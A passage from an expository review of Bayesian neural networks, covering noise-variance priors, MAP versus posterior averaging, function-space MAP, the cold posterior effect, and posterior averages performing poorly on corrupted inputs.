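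Statisticians have long used such priors for mixtures of Gaussians, where a component can collapse onto a single point. *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* proves that an inverse Wishart prior, the multivariate version, keeps the penalised likelihood bounded. Fraley and Raftery, in *Bayesian Regularization for Normal Mixture Estimation and Model-Based Clustering*, found that a prior worth a small fraction of one observation prevented collapse and otherwise gave results similar to maximum likelihood. A prior this weak is less useful for an interpolating network, which has almost no training error left from which to estimate the noise.

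When a second network predicts a different variance for each input, its weights need a penalty as well. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd et al., 2023) added separate L2 penalties to the mean and precision networks and found that a one-dimensional search was enough to choose both strengths. However, a Gaussian prior on a deep network's weights is not a Gaussian prior on its output. If a three-layer network without biases outputs the log-variance, doubling its weights multiplies the log-variance by eight but the penalty by only four. The density can therefore still grow without limit if the fit to the targets is exact.

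Fitting the variance on held-out data, as Jordahn and colleagues do, avoids the problem more reliably. They predict the variance with a linear function of the network's intermediate layers, because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the noise before its last layer.

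## One weight vector compared with the whole posterior

MAP estimation keeps only the highest point of the posterior. In a large network, almost all of the posterior's probability lies far from that point, and rewriting the same model in terms of different weights moves the point. Averaging predictions over the whole posterior avoids both problems and can predict better. But it takes a lot of computation, often works best with an artificially sharpened posterior, and can do worse than MAP on corrupted inputs.

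### The mode is not a typical draw

If a million weights each have an independent Gaussian prior with τ = 1, the expected squared length of the weight vector is one million, so a random draw has a length of about 1,000. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.7, and the chance of a length below 990 is less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Yet the mode is at w = 0, where the density is about e^500,000 times as high as at a typical draw.

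Draws fall far from the mode because there is so little volume near it. Moving out from a radius of 990 to 1,000 lowers the density by a factor of e^9,950, but the volume of a thin shell grows by a factor of about e^10,050, so the shell at 1,000 holds about e^100 times as much probability as the one at 990.

Data narrow the posterior along some directions and leave it almost as wide as the prior along others. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) argues that in large networks the prior tends to determine the posterior's overall scale, and reports measurements that agree. If a training set fixed 10,000 of the million directions exactly and carried no information about the others, a draw from the posterior would still lie at a distance of about 995 from the MAP estimate.

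A point that is untypical of the posterior can still predict well. In linear regression the posterior is Gaussian, so the average prediction equals the prediction of the MAP weights, and MAP loses only the error bars. This no longer holds when the output depends non-linearly on the weights. Suppose a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, wx) and the posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit outputs zero for every input at the mode, while its average output over the posterior is about 0.4|x|.

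MAP estimation also selects the highest peak of the posterior even when a lower, wider peak contains more probability. For example, a peak that is ten times as high as another but half as wide along ten directions contains only about 1% as much probability.

### The mode depends on how the model is written

A probability density is an amount of probability per unit of w, so it changes when the units change. If u is a new variable computed from w, then matching small intervals must contain the same probability, which gives

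p(u) = p(w) / |du/dw|

Let w have a standard Gaussian prior and let u = 1/w. Then |du/dw| = 1/w², so the density of u is proportional to w² exp(−w²/2), which is zero at w = 0 and highest at w = ±√2. Any range of weights has the same probability whether we use w or u, but the point w = 0 has the highest density under w and the lowest under u.

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, used this substitution in a small experiment. They fitted a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions to noisy data, once with the ordinary weights and once with their inverses. MAP with the inverses no longer favored small weights and produced a less smooth curve that used more of the functions. They also give a more extreme case, u = (w − c)³. Because du/dw is zero at w = c, the density of u is infinite there, and MAP returns c whatever the data are.

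Maximum likelihood doesn't have this problem, which comes from the prior. The likelihood is not a density over weights, so a change of variables introduces no factor of du/dw, and the best-fitting model is the same in any parameterization.

The effect also occurs outside neural networks. *Parametrization invariant interpretation of priors and posteriors* (Cerquides, 2021) gives the example of a coin with probability θ of landing heads and a prior proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). As a density over θ, this prior has peaks at 0 and 1. As a density over arcsin θ, its only peak is at θ = 0, and as a density over 1/θ, its only peak is at θ = 1.

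Cerquides corrects for this by dividing the density by the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of outcomes changes with the parameter. Changing the description multiplies this square root by the same extra factor as the density, so the factor cancels. The coin's corrected prior is uniform over coins. With another prior, Beta(1.05, 2.05), the correction moves the mode from about 0.045 to 0.26.

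### The most probable function

Since people use a network for its predictions, they might prefer the most probable function to the most probable weights. Wolpert proposed this in the 1990s, measuring a function by its values at a finite set of inputs. Qiu and colleagues generalised the idea to a distribution over inputs. Their function-space MAP estimate maximises

Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) + log p(w) − ½ log det A(w)

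The first two terms are the ordinary MAP objective. A(w) is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the chosen inputs, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the network's outputs at x with respect to its weights. The determinant is small where changing the weights has little effect on the function. Many weight vectors there give similar functions, so the density over functions is high. For regression with a fixed Gaussian noise variance, A(w) is the Fisher information up to a constant factor, so this is the same correction that Cerquides uses.

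Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a curve made of two Gaussian bumps whose positions and widths are fixed. Their heights are e^a and e^b, where a and b each have a zero-mean Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1.2. The data determine the left bump's height well and the right bump's height poorly.

In the extreme case where the data carried no information about the right bump, ordinary MAP would set b = 0, giving a height of 1. In function-space MAP, the log-determinant adds −b to the objective, which moves the optimum to b = −1.44 and lowers the height to 0.24. The average height under the prior is 2.05, so function-space MAP is further from the average function than ordinary MAP is in this case. With their actual data, Qiu and colleagues found that function-space MAP came closer to the averaged function only when the prior was wider.

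### Why symmetries break function-space MAP

In a neural network, the new objective gives infinite density to some worthless solutions. If two hidden units have the same incoming weight and the same outgoing weight, raising one outgoing weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the function unchanged. A(w) therefore has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant is zero and −½ log det A(w) is infinite. Any network with two identical hidden units is then a global optimum, however badly it fits the data.

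Qiu and colleagues proved more generally that if some rearrangement of the weights never changes the function, then A(w) is singular at every weight vector that the rearrangement leaves unchanged. Swapping two hidden units is such a rearrangement, so almost every standard network has these false optima. The failure resembles the collapse of an unpenalised noise variance, since in both cases the objective can improve without limit for reasons other than a good fit.

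The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units is less harmful. It makes A(w) singular everywhere, not only at special points, so replacing the determinant with the product of the nonzero eigenvalues removes the problem.

Adding a small constant ε to every eigenvalue of A(w) keeps the objective finite, but computing the determinant is still too slow for a large network. When ε is large compared with the eigenvalues, the log-determinant is approximately a constant plus 1/ε times the sum of the eigenvalues. Qiu and colleagues estimate that sum by adding small Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring how much the outputs change. Their practical method, L-MAP, adds a penalty on this change to ordinary regularised training. D'Angelo and colleagues conjectured that gradient noise adds a similar term to ordinary training, which may be one reason the explicit penalty has modest effects.

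### How much the correction gains

Full function-space MAP clearly outperformed ordinary MAP on artificial data that Qiu and colleagues generated with exactly the prior and noise level the model assumed. The curves were sums of sine and cosine waves, with the weights passed through a non-linear function. With few examples, ordinary MAP fitted the noise almost perfectly, while function-space MAP kept its training error near the true noise level and had lower test error. But when the model assumed noise ten times too large, function-space MAP underfitted badly and ordinary MAP was much more stable.

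The team tested L-MAP on real data, where nobody knows the right prior. It had lower error than ordinary MAP on seven of eight small regression problems from the UCI collection, but most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The table shows some of these results, along with image results from 18-layer residual networks. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

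| Data | Measure | Ordinary MAP | L-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval (UCI) | Normalised error | 0.032 | 0.018 |
| White wine (UCI) | Normalised error | 0.758 | 0.714 |
| Power (UCI) | Normalised error | 0.219 | 0.218 |
| Boston housing (UCI) | Normalised error | 0.329 | 0.352 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | Accuracy | 89.2% | 89.2% |
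| CIFAR-10.1 | Calibration error | 6.2% | 4.1% |

The better calibration on CIFAR-10 came from measuring the change in outputs on images from CIFAR-100. Using the training images instead gave a calibration error of 2.6%, no better than ordinary MAP, and using random noise gave 3.0%. None of the three choices improved calibration on Fashion-MNIST.

Qiu and colleagues say that MAP's dependence on parameterisation could be seen as a fundamental pathology, but they question how much it matters in practice, because "we are not reparametrizing our models on the fly". Researchers developed today's architectures and training methods with the standard weights, and would have dropped combinations that worked badly.

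This is a good reply for someone training a standard network with a tuned penalty. But it shows only that the penalty has survived a long selection process, not that the Gaussian prior on standard weights expresses a belief about functions. It also doesn't cover people who change how the weights are parameterized. If an engineer replaces each weight with a product of factors, as Xu and colleagues did, and applies the usual weight decay to the factors, this changes the prior itself as well as the position of its peak.

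Another approach is to state preferences about predictions directly. In *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) treat the ordinary weight penalty as part of a prior fitted to data. They use this prior to derive a regulariser that can include explicit information about which functions are desirable.

### Averaging over the posterior

Written out, the full Bayesian average is

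p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Reparameterizing the weights doesn't change this average, because the changes in density and volume cancel inside the integral. The average can also lead to a different predicted class from MAP. Suppose three solutions have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Keeping only the first solution gives class A a probability of 0.9, while the average gives it 0.48.

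For a deep network the integral has no exact solution, so researchers approximate it in several ways that differ greatly in cost.

The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the MAP weights ŵ of a trained network, using the same curvature matrix H as the evidence framework. The version in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* also replaces the network with a linear function of its weights near ŵ. In regression, the average prediction is then still the MAP prediction, and weight uncertainty adds a variance of J(x)H⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, where J(x) is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to its weights at ŵ. The method takes little computation, but it describes the posterior only near one peak.

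A deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks, as Kim and colleagues did with language models. It covers several peaks of the posterior but leaves out the volume around each. Some newer versions push the networks' weights apart, but this may achieve little because very different weights can produce the same function. Other versions therefore push the predictions apart.

The most accurate approach is to draw weight vectors from the posterior by a long simulation. Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a surface whose height is minus the log posterior density. After following the particle for some distance, the algorithm accepts or rejects the new position using a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Each small step requires the gradient over the entire training set. One draw could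 take tens of thousands of epochs, and the team used 512 specialised processors.

Izmailov et al. (2021) sampled from the posteriors of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a recurrent network that classifies IMDB film reviews. Averaging the sampled networks' predictions gave significantly better results than ordinary training or deep ensembles. Performance changed little when they rescaled the Gaussian prior or replaced it with a logistic distribution or a mixture of Gaussians.

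Izmailov and colleagues also compared separate runs of the sampler. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a single run captured nearly as much variety as several runs together. Some individual weights differed far more between runs, so the runs had explored different weights but largely the same range of predictions.

These results are the best evidence that keeping a single weight vector reduces accuracy. But the long simulation is impractical for training networks for real use, and the methods that need less computation gave noticeably different predictions. Ensembles matched the simulation's predictions more closely than standard variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior.

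### The cold posterior effect

Wenzel and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion a year earlier. They raised the posterior density to a power:

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. Lowering T concentrates it around its peaks, and as T goes to zero all the probability moves to the MAP estimate. For a Gaussian posterior, T = 0.01 divides every standard deviation by ten. Lowering the temperature to T has the same effect as counting each training example 1/T times and multiplying the prior variance by T.

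If the model is right and the calculation exact, T = 1 should give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues found that T = 1 did worse than a single network trained by minibatch gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and test loss improved markedly when T was below 0.1. Even at T = 0.0001, the average over sampled networks was better than both the single network and the average at T = 1. On IMDB, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. This improvement at low temperatures over T = 1 is called the cold posterior effect.

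On CIFAR-10, the single network used a different prior from the sampled ones. Its L2 coefficient was 0.002, at least a hundred times what a standard Gaussian prior implies for 50,000 images. On IMDB the priors matched, but the single network overfitted, so the team reported its best test result from any epoch, which favours that network. Neither point affects the comparison between temperatures, which used the same prior throughout.

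Wenzel and colleagues then looked for a fault in their calculation, since their sampler used faster minibatch gradients instead of the full training set and left out the accept-or-reject step, which could have introduced errors. On small networks with data generated from the prior, the sampler agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and T = 1 was best, as it should be. On the real tasks, changing the batch size didn't remove the effect, and an analysis of how the error depends on the number of sampled networks suggested that drawing more wouldn't either. They concluded that the prior was at least partly responsible.

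### Blaming the Gaussian prior

The case against the Gaussian prior is based on the functions it implies. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for their image network from a standard Gaussian and found that, with a typical draw, the network assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Wider and deeper networks showed a stronger cold posterior effect.

Tran and colleagues argue that results like these are unsurprising because Bayes' theorem follows from the axioms of probability, so a poor posterior must come from a poor prior or likelihood. They adjusted the priors on the weights until networks sampled from them behaved like draws from a chosen Gaussian process, and found large and systematic improvements over other priors on many regression and classification tasks. Fortuin and colleagues reported in 2022 that priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian could also improve predictions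 and weaken the effect.

But simply changing the Gaussian's width was not enough. Wenzel and colleagues tried prior variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature was far below 1 each time. Izmailov and colleagues used Gaussian priors and obtained nearly the best performance at T = 1, which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the prior ruins the posterior.

### Blaming the data

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the effect largely to data augmentation. They used unaltered CIFAR-10 images, whereas Wenzel and colleagues had randomly flipped and cropped them. Augmentation makes it unclear how much evidence an image provides. If an image's altered versions counted as five examples, the log-likelihood should be five times larger, and a sampler that counts the image once would need a lower temperature to compensate. One earlier group had used T = 1/5 for roughly this reason.

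Augmentation cannot be the whole explanation, because Wenzel and colleagues also saw the effect on IMDB, where augmentation did not complicate their likelihood. Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect could persist even when they treated augmentation in a properly Bayesian way.

Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offer a different explanation, based on the labels, in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They argue that common priors imply much more label noise than clean benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain. People have usually filtered and checked these data sets. If a data set kept an image only when five people independently agreed on its class, that label should count as five ordinary labels, and counting it once would make the posterior too wide.

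Linear regression shows why cooling can fix this. Lowering the temperature from 1 to T multiplies both the noise variance σ² and the prior variance τ² by T. Their ratio stays the same, so the ridge estimate doesn't change, but the error bars shrink. If the assumed noise was too large, the cooled posterior may describe the data better. For Gaussian process regression, Adlam and colleagues show that every temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under a modified prior. Classification has no exact equivalent, but they argue that cooling may still express the reasonable belief that labeling the training images again would reveal little.

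### Blaming the approximation

The newest evidence points to the methods people use to approximate the posterior. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* compared seven such methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. It used Gaussian priors and three alternatives with heavier tails, without any augmentation. Switching between priors barely changed the results, but the size of the cold posterior effect varied greatly between methods:

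| Method | Cold posterior effect | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian for each weight | Strong | Weakest, even at the best temperature |
| Laplace approximation | Varied | Good test loss, poor calibration |
| Ensembles with repulsion between weights | Weak | Often matched or beat the single MAP network |
| Ensembles with repulsion between predictions | Slight | Often matched or beat the single MAP network |

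Odgers and colleagues (2026) suggest that the effect may be strong with independent Gaussians because this approximation can make the weights look too certain and the predictions too uncertain at the same time. In the earlier regression with two nearly identical inputs, the true posterior variance of the prediction is 0.01 when both inputs equal 1. Each weight has a true variance of 0.25, but the best approximation with independent weights gives each a variance of about 0.0099 because it cannot represent errors that cancel. The prediction's variance is then 0.0198, about twice the true value, and a temperature of ½ would correct it.

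This makes it harder to treat a benefit from cooling as evidence against the Gaussian prior. However, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* does not rule out the prior as a cause of that benefit. The experiments fixed each prior's scale, tested only simple priors on individual weights, and selected training settings by accuracy, which may have hidden differences in the quality of the predicted probabilities. All three data sets also have clean labels, so Adlam and colleagues' explanation remains possible.

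Augmentation, clean labels and crude approximations can each produce the effect, so it probably has several causes. *Priors Matter* (2025) notes a proof that, with enough data and under some other conditions, temperature has no influence on predictive performance. It therefore studies reinforcement learning, where an agent starts with few examples and needs good uncertainty estimates as well as good predictions. The prior also matters most when samples are small. When Wenzel and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set, MAP's test loss rose sharply while averaging at T = 1 worsened gradually, but on IMDB averaging worsened faster than MAP.

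### Averaging can fail on corrupted inputs

Izmailov and colleagues found that their nearly exact posterior averages did worse on corrupted images than a single network trained in the ordinary way, although they had expected the averages to cope well with unfamiliar data. In a second paper the same year, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues traced the problem to weights on inputs that carry no information during training.

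Suppose a pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The weight on that pixel has no effect on the likelihood, so its posterior is the same as its prior. MAP sets the weight to zero, where the Gaussian density is highest, while a draw from the posterior has a random weight with standard deviation τ. This makes no difference on images where the pixel is still black. If noise or a change in brightness makes the pixel nonzero at test time, the MAP network still ignores it, but each sampled network responds according to the random weight it drew.

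Many such pixels can change the predicted class. Imagine a network with one ReLU unit that receives −1 from the informative part of an image. The log-odds of class A are the unit's output minus 1. The unit is off, so class A has a probability of 27%. Now let a corruption raise 400 border pixels, black throughout training, to 0.5. With τ = 1, their random weights add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the unit's input:

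| | Clean image | Corrupted image |
|---|---|---|
| MAP probability of class A | 27% | 27% |
| Averaged probability of class A | 27% | 55% |

The noise can make the unit's output large but not negative, so the errors don't cancel in the average. The same happens when a combination of pixels, rather than a single pixel, never varies in the training images.

MAP does better here because it sets the weights on border pixels that never vary in training to exactly zero. Such weights are untypical, since they are very unlikely draws from the prior and the data give no evidence for them, but they are a good choice if the new variation is irrelevant to the class. Averaging over the posterior retains the prior's assumption that border pixels may matter as much as any others. A prior with a smaller variance along directions that never vary in training would reduce the problem.

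The Gaussian prior also gives MAP an advantage over maximum likelihood in this case. Without a penalty, the gradient for a weight on an always-black pixel is zero, so gradient descent leaves the weight at its random starting value. The trained network then responds to corruption much like one with that weight drawn at random. Weight decay gradually shrinks the weight towards zero.

The disagreement between sampled networks can still be useful. Izmailov and colleagues found that averaging the networks' predictions detected inputs from outside the training distribution well, even though it classified corrupted images poorly. A less confident prediction may be more useful than an accurate guess to someone who can refuse to classify a doubtful image.
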